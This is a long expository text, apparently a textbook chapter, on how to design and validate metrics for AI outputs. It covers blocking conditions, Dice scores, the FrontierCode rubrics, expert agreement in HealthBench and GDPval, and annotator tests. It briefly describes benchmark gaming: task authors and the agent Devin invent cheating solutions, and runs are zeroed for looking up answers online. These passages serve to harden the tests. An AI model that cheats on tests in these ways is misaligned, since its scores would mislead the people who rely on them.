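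Blocking conditions fail more answers than average recall would suggest. If an assistant states each needed fact 95% of the time, and its omissions are independent, its average recall is 0.95. But only 81% of its answers contain all four facts, and on a question with ten needed facts, only 60% would be complete. The checker's mistakes compound in the same way, so a checker that overlooks 2% of the facts in front of it will wrongly fail about 8% of complete four-fact answers. The library should therefore block only on facts that a reader can't do without, and put facts that are merely helpful into the graded part.

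A middle course is strict priority, in which the evaluator compares outputs on the most important quality and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetricMate*, asked six people, most of them software engineers, to write criteria for a chatbot that collects patients' details at a hospital. Participants suggested that ranking criteria was often more meaningful than weighting them equally, and one wanted "priority based only on safety" where the stakes were high. Six people are too few to show how common that preference is. If the safety grades are noisy, strict priority can also let a meaningless difference of half a point decide the whole comparison.

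### Averages and worst cases

An average score can look excellent even when some readers make a wasted trip. It can show whether "readers usually get what they need", but not whether "no reader makes a wasted trip", because that depends on the worst case.

An evaluator who wants the average must still decide what to average over. Suppose a medical imaging algorithm scores 0.9 on each of 80 scans of one patient and 0.5 on every scan of four other patients, who have five scans each. The average over scans is 0.82. The average over patients, which matters more to a hospital that expects new patients, is 0.58. Reinke and colleagues list ignoring this difference among the common mistakes in their field. The library would make the same mistake if three-quarters of its test questions were about opening hours and it simply averaged over all questions.

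The lowest single score is a poor measure of the worst case, because it tends to fall as the evaluator adds questions and a single marking error can determine it. The share of answers that omit a needed fact is steadier. Finding rare failures still requires a long test. If an assistant fails on 1% of questions, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no failures, while a test of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

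### Text overlap, programmed rules and LLM judges

The evaluator also needs a way to decide whether an answer meets each condition. Text-overlap metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer. They suit criteria about wording, such as a requirement that the assistant quote a legal notice verbatim. For other criteria, overlap is only a proxy for meaning, and it misses negations just as the library's keyword search does.

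A programmed rule is best for anything a computer can check conclusively, such as word count, whether a link works or whether code runs. Criteria such as "mentions photo identification in any form" and "easy to follow" require a reader, which at scale usually means an LLM judge with a rubric. The judge's task is easier if the evaluator splits a vague quality into smaller checks. Gebreegziabher and colleagues give the example of splitting "friendliness" into assertions such as the use of greetings. However, these checks can miss part of the original quality, a problem called construct underrepresentation. For example, a curt reply that begins with "Hello" passes the greeting check.

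An evaluator can combine these methods. For example, the library could count words with a program and have a judge look for the four facts.

### Describing the problem before choosing a metric

Researchers in medical imaging have developed a procedure for making such choices. This is useful because metrics are often chosen out of habit. Reinke and colleagues collected the designs of 138 imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2022, and in 24% of them the organizers had based their choice of metrics on common practice. In three competitions, the organizers had unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same metric.

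A favourite metric in this field is the Dice score, which compares the area an algorithm marks as, say, a lesion with the area an expert marked. If A is the expert's set of pixels and B is the algorithm's,

Dice = 2|A∩B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

where |A∩B| is the number of pixels in both sets. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is also the F-measure at β = 1 with pixels in place of facts, since precision is |A∩B| ÷ |B| and recall is |A∩B| ÷ |A|.

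If an algorithm marks 4 pixels for a 4-pixel lesion but puts one of them just outside it, its score is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75. The same error on a 400-pixel lesion gives 2 × 399 ÷ (400 + 400) = 0.9975, so one misplaced pixel lowers the score a hundred times as much on the small lesion. The expert's outline could easily be off by a pixel too, and then a flawless algorithm would score 0.75 on the small lesion.

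Dice can also give the less useful algorithm a higher score. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 400 pixels and two of 10. An algorithm that outlines the large one perfectly but misses both small ones scores 2 × 400 ÷ (420 + 400) = 0.98. An algorithm that finds all three but marks only 300 pixels of the large one scores 2 × 320 ÷ (420 + 320) = 0.86. A doctor checking whether a cancer has spread needs the second algorithm. "Find every lesion" is a blocking condition, like "contains all", and a measure of total area doesn't test for it.

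In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) ask the user to describe the problem before looking at any metric. The description, which they call a problem fingerprint, is a list of properties, each recorded as yes or no or as one of a few categories. It begins with the kind of problem: labelling a whole image, finding objects, marking regions, or marking each object separately. It then covers what the users care about, what the structures look like, how the data set was put together and what the algorithm returns. For example, planning radiotherapy requires exact contours, while tracking cells may depend more on where their centres are. The same type of algorithm could do both jobs, but it would need different metrics for each.

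A flowchart leads from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. For marking regions, it recommends an overlap metric such as Dice unless the structures are consistently small and the expert outlines may be imprecise, as with the 4-pixel lesion. It generally adds a second metric for boundaries, because two outlines with very different edges can have the same Dice score. Maier-Hein and colleagues also warn against choosing a metric because the algorithm used it in training. The metric should be chosen according to the users' interest and can then guide the training.

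A consortium of 73 experts developed the flowchart through five workshops and nine surveys, and in the final round no more than 7% disagreed with any part of it. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks a way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, so they relied on consensus, outside feedback and worked examples. Because the experts agreed about metrics in general, a hospital that follows the flowchart still has to check whether the scores match its own radiologists' judgement of the outlines.

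The library could write its own fingerprint in half a page, recording which facts a reader can't do without, whether a partial answer is useful, how often each kind of question comes up, and how much the staff trust their list of facts.

### FrontierCode: "would the maintainer merge this?"

Programmers have a simple success criterion for a proposed change to shared software, which is whether the maintainer (the person responsible for the project) would merge it into the code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark on that question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June 2026. Older coding benchmarks mainly tested whether a change worked, but Lu and colleagues cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which high-scoring models often produced changes that maintainers wouldn't accept.

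More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They broke "mergeable" down into six axes.

| Axis | What the change must do | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Solve the problem | Runs the graders' tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the names the solution uses |
| Regression safety | Break nothing that worked before | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
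| Mechanical cleanliness | Pass the project's build and style checks | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Include tests that capture the desired behaviour | Runs the new tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Touch only what it needs to | Limits the files and lines that may change, sometimes with a language model's help |
| Code quality | Follow the project's conventions and stay readable | Has a language model review the change against written instructions |

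For each task, the maintainers then divided the checks into blockers, which would stop a merge if failed, and weighted points for qualities such as style. A solution scores 0 if it fails any blocker, and otherwise gets the weighted total of the checks it passes. Cognition also reports the pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocker, so it uses a blocking condition, a grade and a pass mark together.

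One task shows how strict this can be. It asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users see the same text either way, but the maintainer had required the whole message to go through the function, as a blocker, because a later change to the function could otherwise send half of a warning somewhere else. The model's working code therefore scored 0. Whether that is fair depends on whether the maintainer would have refused the change. Lu and colleagues say that any change meeting the standards would be approved, but they report no trial comparing rubric scores with the verdicts of maintainers who judged changes without the rubric.

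Cognition does report several tests of its rubrics. Each task's author first plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. If it passes, the rubric is too loose. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and if that fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. If two of them got the same score, the rubric would be too coarse to tell good work from adequate work. Cognition also asks Devin to invent new ways of cheating, and its researchers work through a random subset of tasks themselves to check that the grading is fair.

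Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement but define it in two different ways. Near the top of their article, they say FrontierCode's false-positive rate, meaning how often it accepts wrong solutions, is 81% lower than that of an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and they count rejections of correct solutions among those errors. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly accepts 20 solutions and wrongly rejects another 20. Cutting only the false acceptances by 81% leaves about 24 errors out of 40, while cutting all errors by 81% leaves about 8. The first claim is narrower and safer to rely on. Neither claim covers the weighted points, which have no simple right answer to check against.

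Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, made the standard stricter. Tasks have 43% more blockers, and many of the checks concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that the instructions don't state but a competent programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and neighbouring code has the same bug, the solution should fix both. Extra blockers lower scores even if each one is no harder to meet. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each blocker would pass 70% of tasks with seven blockers each, but 60% with ten.

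All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led on both, with 54.6% on the older version and 45.5% on the newer, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.3% and 42.8%. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points.

The wider gaps, which Cognition counts as an advantage, make the models easier to rank but don't show that the ranking is right. Cognition's benchmark also includes its own model, SWE-2, launched in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 came third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, so Cognition's new rules at least did not favour its own model.

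### Constructed answers for the library

The library can use this method on a smaller scale. It starts with an answer that everyone accepts: "To renew your card, come to any branch in person before it expires. Bring photo ID and £5." The evaluator makes one change at a time, writing down beforehand whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same. The table shows four such changes for three metrics from the earlier sections: the keyword search, NIST's F-score at β = 5, and the vital recall that NIST used in 2024 under a word limit. The original answer scores 1 on all three.

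| Change | Example | What the score should do | Keyword search | F-score, β = 5 | Vital recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a needed fact | Leave out the £5 | Fall to 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Add padding | 25 words on the library's history | Fall a little | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | "a passport or driving licence" for "photo ID" | Stay the same | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a falsehood | "We are open on Sundays" | Fall to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

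All three scores fail. Each moves in the right direction when the fee is removed, but counts the fee as a quarter of the answer, even though the rest should count only if the fee is present. None changes in response to the falsehood. None penalizes the padding either, because the padded answer is still within 50 words and within the F-score's allowance of 400 characters.

By filling in the third column, the staff can discover disagreements about the definition before anyone writes code. For example, a librarian who thinks any answer under 50 words is short enough would write "stay the same" beside the padding.

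A metric that meets all four expectations isn't hard to design. It could give 0 if a needed fact is missing or a statement is false, and otherwise 100 points minus one for each word over 25. Complete and accurate answers should get at least, say, 10 points, or one of 125 words would score the same as an answer without the fee. A person or a program still has to recognise the facts and the falsehoods. If an LLM judge does this, the evaluator should test the four changes on several dozen questions, since a judge that handles the fee correctly may get a closing time wrong. A judge may also grade the same answer differently on a second run, so a fall in the score means little unless it is larger than the usual variation.

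Each change to a test answer should alter only one thing. Deleting a fact, such as a fee, also shortens the answer, so a metric with a steep length penalty might give a long answer a higher score after the deletion. Replacing the fact with harmless words of the same length keeps the length constant.

Another test, which requires no new writing, is to pair each question with the answer to a different question and check that the scores fall sharply. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, did this with 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Five small language models answered the questions, and people's posted replies served as references. One of the metrics was BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. The real answers averaged 85.3% to 86.6%, but these high scores were weak evidence of agreement with the human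 replies because the swapped answers scored only one to three points lower.

Cosine similarity, which compares a single representation of each whole text, separated real answers from swapped ones much better, with averages about two standard deviations apart. But the averages for any two of the five models differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The precision version of BERTScore seemed to separate the models, with differences of up to 0.63 standard deviations, until Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length and the largest difference fell to 0.09. Most of the apparent difference came from answer length, which averaged between 12 and 33 words depending on the model.

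Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that metrics good at recognising a relevant answer are bad at ranking systems. But the five models may simply have been about equally good, since three LLM judges also separated them only weakly. Human ratings could show which explanation is right. Swapping in an unrelated answer is also an easy test. A library assistant asked about card renewal is unlikely to say anything as bad as an answer about gardening, so a metric can pass the test and still fail to detect a missing fee.

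### Failures nobody imagined

One objection to all these tests is that authors test only for the failures they can imagine. People often can't describe a fault even when it is in front of them, which makes them unlikely to write a test for it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that their participants easily picked out bad replies from the hospital chatbot but struggled to say what was wrong. One stopped at a reply containing the phrase "it sucks" and said only, "They should not be like that."

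FrontierCode's history supports the objection. From version 1.1 on, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores 0 if Cognition flags it for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a source that contains the solution. Testing the score on deliberately bad solutions would not expose this problem, because a copied solution may be flawless. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition audited the solutions that the projects had adopted, and one of its agents found a security hole in one. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution now differs from the project's own.

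The tests also depend on how their author understands the criterion. A programmer who believes that readers can pay the £5 later won't list the fee as a needed fact, and the metric will pass every test without checking for it. A librarian could catch that mistake in ten minutes by reading through the table.

The objection is right that passing a test on constructed answers doesn't establish a metric, but failing one is enough to reject it. If the score stays at 1 after a falsehood is added, the metric is wrong for this criterion, however well it agrees with experts on other answers. Constructed answers are worth trying first because they take less work than convening a panel. A single very long one would have exposed the weak length penalty that BBN's baseline later benefited from. No constructed answer could have shown Voorhees how much extra reading people would accept to avoid missing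 a fact, because that depends on their preferences.

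## Expert judgement as the standard, and how far experts agree with one another

Once a metric has passed its tests on constructed answers, the evaluator has to choose a standard to compare it with on real answers. The library could ask its desk staff, ask its readers, or count how many readers renewed their cards, and these standards can give different results.

### Opinion, preference and outcome

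Who counts as an expert depends on the criterion. A desk librarian can judge whether an answer is complete because she knows everything that will be needed at the desk, but she is a poorer judge of whether it is clear to a newcomer because she already knows what it means.

Job titles and years of experience are only indirect evidence of expertise. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with professionals on work from 44 occupations, required its experts to have at least four years in the occupation and to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The library can test expertise more directly by mixing a few constructed answers with the real ones, such as an answer that omits the fee. A librarian who passes that answer isn't ready to serve as the standard.

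A lay preference is what someone likes, whether or not they can check it against the criterion. Readers might prefer an answer that calls renewal free because they don't know about the £5 charge. Their preference is the right standard when the criterion is that readers enjoy using the assistant, but a bad one when the criterion is completeness.

An outcome is what happens after someone acts on the output, such as a reader renewing a card in one visit or a patient recovering. Outcomes shouldn't always override expert judgement, even though experts can often only predict them. A single good outcome is almost no evidence that the advice was good, because most people with a cold recover whatever a chatbot tells them, and some readers carry photo ID whether or not they were told to bring it.

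Evaluators should trust a measured outcome over the experts' judgement when the criterion is about that outcome and they can trace the difference in outcome to the outputs. Suppose the librarians prefer answer A to answer B, and the library shows each to a thousand readers chosen at random. If 85% of A's readers renew in one visit and 95% of B's do, the librarians were wrong about which answer serves readers better. They may still be right that A is more complete, but perhaps it lists so many exceptions that readers miss the fee.

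Often there is no outcome to measure against, or it arrives years too late, and expert judgement is then the best standard available. An earlier decision by other experts is also a judgement rather than an outcome, and experts may not repeat it. In METR's experiments, maintainers accepted only 68% of code changes that projects had already merged.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

In 2018, researchers found no significant difference between people's ratings of machine and professional translations from Chinese to English, and claimed that machines had reached human level. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions the choice of raters, who were bilingual crowd workers paid online by the task. Earlier studies had supported the use of crowd workers, but those studies used older, weaker translation systems. The raters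 also saw sentences without the surrounding text, so they couldn't notice errors that only show up in context.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of raters matters. The study used ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten of Chinese-to-English, mostly from systems in a 2020 contest. Human translators produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones. Professional translators marked every error they could find. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers graded each segment, roughly a sentence, from 0 to 6. The table shows where five of the translations placed in each ranking.

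| Translation | Official contest | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, into German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| OPPO (machine), into German | 2nd | 6th | 5th | 5th |
| Human translation B, into English | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| DiDi (machine), into English | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| THUNLP (machine), into English | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

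The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both languages, but the contest's crowd workers ranked the human paraphrase last. Linguists had made that paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

The contest's raters differed from the professionals in more than expertise. The raters for German included researchers and translators, and the raters for English compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. The crowd workers and professionals who both used the 0–6 scale can be compared more directly. For German, the crowd workers' averages ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, so the crowd workers hardly distinguished between the translations. Some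 of the difference in rankings may be due to chance, because each segment got one grade from the crowd and three from professionals.

Freitag and colleagues treat the error marks as a "platinum standard" and measure everything else against them. Low agreement with that standard doesn't by itself show that the crowd was wrong. Two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, reached nearly the same order, which is stronger evidence against the crowd.

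The choice of experts can also change the verdict on a metric. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared LLM judges with ratings that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 news summaries. For the seven largest judges, the rank correlation with people's estimates of quality was 0.41 when all eight raters were included and 0.69 when only the experts were. An evaluator using the mixed panel might have rejected judges that the experts largely agreed with.

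### Rating protocols

A rating protocol specifies what raters see, what they record and how the evaluator divides the work among them. In the error-marking protocol, a translator highlights each error, names its type and labels it major or minor. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and any other minor error adds 1. A segment with one major mistranslation and two slightly awkward phrases therefore scores 7, and lower scores are better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable.

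When professionals gave a single grade, their ranking of whole systems was almost the same as the ranking from error marks. The two protocols agreed much less on single segments, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.5. A library choosing between two assistants could use one grade per answer, but to find out which answers are bad, it should have its staff mark the missing and false facts.

Raters differ in strictness. Among the translators who graded translations from Chinese, the strictest recorded 26% more error points than average and the most lenient 29% fewer. If the strictest had graded only DiDi's output, DiDi would have looked worse than it was. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by giving each translator all ten versions of the same documents, unlabelled and in random order.

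They also calculated that an evaluation would need about 950 rated segments per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese to expect a τ of 0.9 between its ranking and the one from the full data. With a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents was better than rating a few documents in full.

Smaller projects can use the same precautions. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had four trained raters score 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. The researchers chose the 60 to include long and short remarks, complete sentences and fragments. Three raters judged each interpretation, so each rater had 45. The raters could read the full transcript and had a written rubric describing low and high scores. The library could copy this plan almost unchanged. It should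 also hide the metric's scores from the librarians and have them grade separately, because verdicts reached in discussion don't show how far they would have agreed alone.

### Agreement in HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) grades AI models' answers to medical questions against rubrics written by physicians. To test the automatic grader, OpenAI asked physicians whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one criterion. Nearly all the cases had exactly two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

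Borgohain and Mariathas report that physician–physician and model–physician agreement both ranged from 55% to 75%. These figures can hardly be percentages of matching verdicts, since physicians disagreed on only 19% to 30% of cases in each of HealthBench's seven themes. They are closer to the benchmark's macro F1 scores. Macro F1 is the F-measure at β = 1, calculated separately for "met" and "not met" and averaged, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Physicians' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes, and GPT-4.1, the model that served as grader, scored 0.709 overall. On this measure, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

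Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven furthest from the average, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. They attribute 81.8% of the variance in verdicts to the individual case, but that figure overstates the disagreement because it includes real differences in quality between answers, which physicians may agree on.

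*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case, uses GPT-5.1 and a smaller, physician-supervised model as graders. Its physicians also influence the scoring rule, which gives no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria, with a threshold of 10 out of 30.

In GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a professional's and chose the better one or called a tie. The tasks included spreadsheets, legal documents and engineering designs, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names, but experts could sometimes guess the source because, for example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

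They scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0. The agreement between two verdicts is

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Two opposite preferences have an agreement of 0, and a preference and a tie have 0.5. Averaged over the tasks, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. A grader that tossed a coin between the model and the professional would average 50%. The experts exceeded that by about 21 points and the automatic grader by about 16, roughly three-quarters as much.

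The grader agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models, which matters because OpenAI also made the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't score them reliably. They still recommend grading by human experts as the main method.

### The expert ceiling

The expert ceiling is the highest agreement with experts that we can expect a metric to reach, given how often those experts agree with one another. It is higher than the experts' own agreement. Suppose two librarians each judge 90% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers. A perfect metric agrees with each of them on 90%.

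For grades on a scale, the calculation uses reliability. Treat each score as a true part plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true part. If the metric's errors and the expert's errors are independent, they add nothing to the covariance of the two sets of scores, but they do make each set more spread out. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the true part is √reliability times that of the scores. Therefore,

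observed correlation = true correlation × √(metric reliability × expert reliability)

The true correlation is the one we would see without random error. An evaluator can estimate a single expert's reliability by having two similar experts grade the same outputs and correlating their grades.

Suppose two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the metric always gives the same output the same score. The ceiling on the metric's correlation with one expert's scores is then √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.65 is close to that ceiling and implies a true correlation of 0.65 ÷ 0.71 = 0.92. If the metric is an LLM judge with a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling falls to 0.67.

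Averaging several experts raises the ceiling, because their independent errors partly cancel. If one expert has reliability r, the average of k experts has

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four experts with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, which raises the ceiling to √0.8 = 0.89. The same metric's observed correlation would rise from 0.65 to about 0.82. Another four experts would raise the ceiling by only 0.05, so the library would probably learn more by having them grade different answers.

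A metric that only matches the level of agreement between two experts is therefore still below the ceiling. In the example, it would have an observed correlation of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.71. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement among physicians, rather than a weakness in GPT-4.1, explains the model's macro F1. Disagreement does lower the best possible score, but GPT-4.1 may not have reached it. If physicians' mistakes were independent and equally likely in either direction, agreement on 77.5% of cases would mean that each physician was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect grader would match a physician's verdict that often.

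A metric can therefore also agree with experts better than they agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, a medical evaluation in which agreement was 0.47 between a jury of language models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we treat 0.43 as a single clinician's reliability, the ceiling on the jury's score is 0.66. The jury could score 0.47 without superhuman medical judgement, and Borgohain and Mariathas think its score probably reflects greater consistency.

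Experts are also inconsistent with themselves. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who read the same slide twice repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline condition, only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between its physicians reflects lasting differences of opinion. The library could check this for its own graders by having them grade ten answers again a week later.

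The formula assumes that experts' errors are independent, but experts who trained together often share mistakes. If every librarian remembers the old £3 fee, they will all mark the correct answer wrong. Their reliability will look excellent, but averaging their ratings won't remove the error, and a metric that makes the same mistake will score higher for it. Reliability also depends on the answers being rated. It drops when they are all about equally good, because their true quality varies less, so the library can't reuse a ceiling it estimated on a different set.

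### The alternative annotator test

The ceiling helps us judge how good a metric's correlation is, but deciding whether the metric may replace a person requires a separate rule. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They leave out each expert in turn and check whether the metric or the omitted expert is closer to the other experts' judgements.

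The test needs at least three experts, and 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough. For example, Ann, Ben, Cara and an LLM judge might each mark the same 100 library answers as complete or incomplete.

1. Leave Ann out. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining experts, Ben and Cara, who gave the same verdict as the judge. Then do the same for Ann. (For numerical grades, the test uses the typical distance from the others' grades.)
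2. Count the answers on which the judge's share is at least as high as Ann's, and the answers on which Ann's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. Say the judge is closer on 8 answers, Ann is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. The judge's rate is 88% and Ann's is 92%.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ann's rate, because a judge that costs far less may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.2, the judge's 88% has to beat 72%.
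4. Use a t-test to check that the judge's lead is larger than chance would explain. Here t is about −3.6, so the judge beats Ann.
5. Repeat the comparison for Ben and Cara, and correct for having run three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

With an allowance of 0.1, t would be about −1.3 and the judge would not beat Ann. The allowance can therefore determine the result, as it did in Calderon and colleagues' data. The models they examined passed on almost every data set when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05.

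Calderon and colleagues give the judge the largest allowance when it is compared with experts, because experts are expensive and usually more reliable. They accept any value that the researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes, so a hospital would have good reason to set it close to zero. A report that the judge "passed" means little unless it states the value used.

Six models were tested on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. When given simple instructions and no examples, every model failed on two of the three expert-labelled data sets.

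The test works poorly when most verdicts are the same. People gave 89% of the summaries in one set the top mark for factual consistency. A judge that always gave the top mark would pass, because it would tie with the experts so often. The library would have this problem if nearly all its answers were complete. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer verdicts, which prevents a judge that never detects a missing fact from passing.

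The original test also needs the same people to grade all the outputs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 data sets didn't meet. It draws three human verdicts for each output, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the swap. It repeats this many times with resampled outputs. By default, the judge passes if the swap is reasonably certain to raise disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement after the swap has to stay above 0.56.

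With step-by-step reasoning, the 18 models passed the test in 35% of 201 pairings of model and data set. When each model could use its best prompt, they passed in 47%. One data set, which involved labelling small photographs, had correct labels to check the test against. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people on it, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task like this one, where people were right 94% of the time.

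Passing the test means almost nothing when human agreement is low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. If the librarians barely agree on what "complete" means, they should resolve that before anyone tests whether a machine can replace them.

### Changing criteria, several correct ratings and persuasive style

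Experts often revise their criteria while they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, and Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) note in *iRULER* that evaluators add, split and revise criteria as they see more outputs. A librarian grading answers might accept "bring ID" in the first thirty, then remember that the desk turned away a reader who brought a bank card, and insist on "photo ID" from then on. Her verdicts now follow two different criteria, so a metric that applies either one consistently will appear to make mistakes.

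The librarians should expect to revise the rubric, because forbidding revisions would preserve the worse definition. They can grade a trial batch, argue about it, rewrite the rubric and then grade a fresh batch without changing the rules. If someone finds a serious gap halfway through, they should fix it and regrade from the beginning. They should not make changes after seeing which ones would improve the metric's agreement with their grades, because the comparison would then no longer be independent.

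A harder problem is that an output can have more than one correct rating, as Guerdan and colleagues (2025) argue. For example, the answer "bring your passport" names a document that the desk accepts but doesn't say that a driving licence would also do. One librarian could reasonably mark the photo-ID fact as present and another as partly present. If each has to choose one mark, they will disagree although neither has made a mistake, and the ceiling formula will count the difference as error.

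Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every rating they consider reasonable. The metric is then wrong only if it gives a rating outside that set. This makes the standard more lenient where the criterion is open to interpretation and keeps it strict elsewhere. For example, no librarian would accept "present" for an answer that omits the fee.

Before collecting sets of ratings, though, the evaluator should check whether the question was clear. In HealthBench, a separate group of physicians labelled some cases as medically ambiguous and others as missing context or badly phrased. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases that were only medically ambiguous, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the phrasing was unclear. Clearer cases might therefore help, but only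 somewhat, since these labels explained just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Some raters disagree because their perspectives differ, and rewriting the question won't change that. A judge that follows the larger group of raters can pass Omar and colleagues' test while consistently disagreeing with the smaller group. The researchers suggest testing the judge against each group separately when both matter. The library might do this with staff who serve children and staff who run the archive.

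Experts may also be swayed by style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) found that an assertive tone changed how many factual errors people noticed. The raters were crowd workers, so the result may not fully apply to specialists, but a librarian in a hurry could easily trust a confident answer too. If an LLM judge is swayed in the same way, it will agree with the experts for a bad reason, and neither the ceiling nor the annotator test will reveal this.

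Asking for specific errors helps, because a rater who has to point to a mistake can't mark an answer down just for sounding odd. Freitag and colleagues give this as a reason why error marking avoids penalising non-literal translations. Error marking helps less with mistakes hidden by smooth writing, so the library should also have its staff check each fact against the rules. To measure how much the wording still affects the marks, the library can write the same facts once confidently and once hesitantly, and see whether the marks for completeness change.

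Length can have a similar effect on automatic graders. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

However, style can be a legitimate part of what experts judge. GDPval's experts often considered structure, formatting and appearance, as a client would. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. An overall verdict may suit someone who needs slides for a meeting, but someone who needs correct calculations should ask the experts to mark accuracy separately.

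## Agreement on single answers: error rates, chance and corrected scores

Suppose the librarians have marked 100 of the assistant's answers as complete or incomplete, and the metric has passed or failed the same 100. The table counts each combination of verdicts. Its last column shows the counts for a second assistant, which gives far more incomplete answers.

| Verdicts | First assistant | Second assistant |
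|---|---|---|
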